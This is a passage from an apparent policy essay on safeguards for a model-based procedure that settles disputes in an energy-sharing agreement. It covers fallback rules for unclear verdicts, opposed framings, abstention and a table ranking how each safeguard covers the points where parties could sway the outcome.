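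Abstaining when confidence is low can make the remaining verdicts more accurate. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human judgments made with high confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgments were left. An agreement with a similarly strict standard would settle most hard disputes by its fallback rule, so the negotiators should give that rule at least as much attention as the simulation.

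Every time the verdict flips, the party favoured by the fallback gains. If an unclear verdict leaves the energy where it is, the alliance opposing the proposal benefits. A more even fallback, such as granting half of the request, changes who wants an unclear verdict. A party with a 30% chance of winning everything would accept half, so weak claims would become worth making, and parties would ask for twice what they wanted.

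The enforcer could instead refer unclear cases to living representatives of both alliances. This would give a say to people who live under the agreement but never consented to its procedure. It would also let the stronger alliance use its strength in negotiations, which the enforcer exists to prevent. A temporary default could limit the damage. For example, it could grant a small share of the energy that lapses after ten years unless both sides renew it, though opponents could wait for it to lapse. Whatever the fallback, it would help to require that a framing withstand the other side's objections before triggering it. This would stop a party from forcing an abstention with a description that is false or mentions only its own reasons.

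### Which points of control each safeguard covers

The table ranks the safeguards by how well they cover the six points of control in the energy dispute.

| Safeguard | Covers well | Covers in part | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed procedure | Wording, model, aggregation rule | Record, decision to ask | Description of new facts |
| 2. Opposed framings | Wording, description of new facts | Record, decision to ask | Model, aggregation rule |
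| 3. Testing on living signatories | Model | Wording, record | Description of new facts, aggregation rule, decision to ask |
| 4. Averaging | None | Wording, record, description of new facts | Model, aggregation rule, decision to ask |
| 5. Abstention | None | None | All six |

A fixed procedure comes first because it settles the model and the aggregation rule before anyone knows whom they will favour. Its main weakness is that it can't settle in advance how new facts will be described. Opposed framings address this best, so the two safeguards should be used together. Opposed framings also guard against bias in deciding whether to query the model, but only if either alliance can demand a query.

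Testing on living signatories covers fewer points, but it is the only safeguard that can show that every framing is wrong in the same direction. It also has the strongest statistical basis, whereas the case for opposed framings relies on debates about other subjects. Averaging covers no point well because someone chooses which framings to include. Abstention ranks last because another safeguard must first reveal that the answer changes with the framing, and the people who wrote the fallback then decide the outcome.

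None of the five safeguards fully protects the record, because an alliance can't object to the omission of a letter it has never seen. Giving each side a complete copy of the record on the day of signing would take little effort and would let either side prove later that something was missing. It would not help with letters that a delegate's family had never shared.
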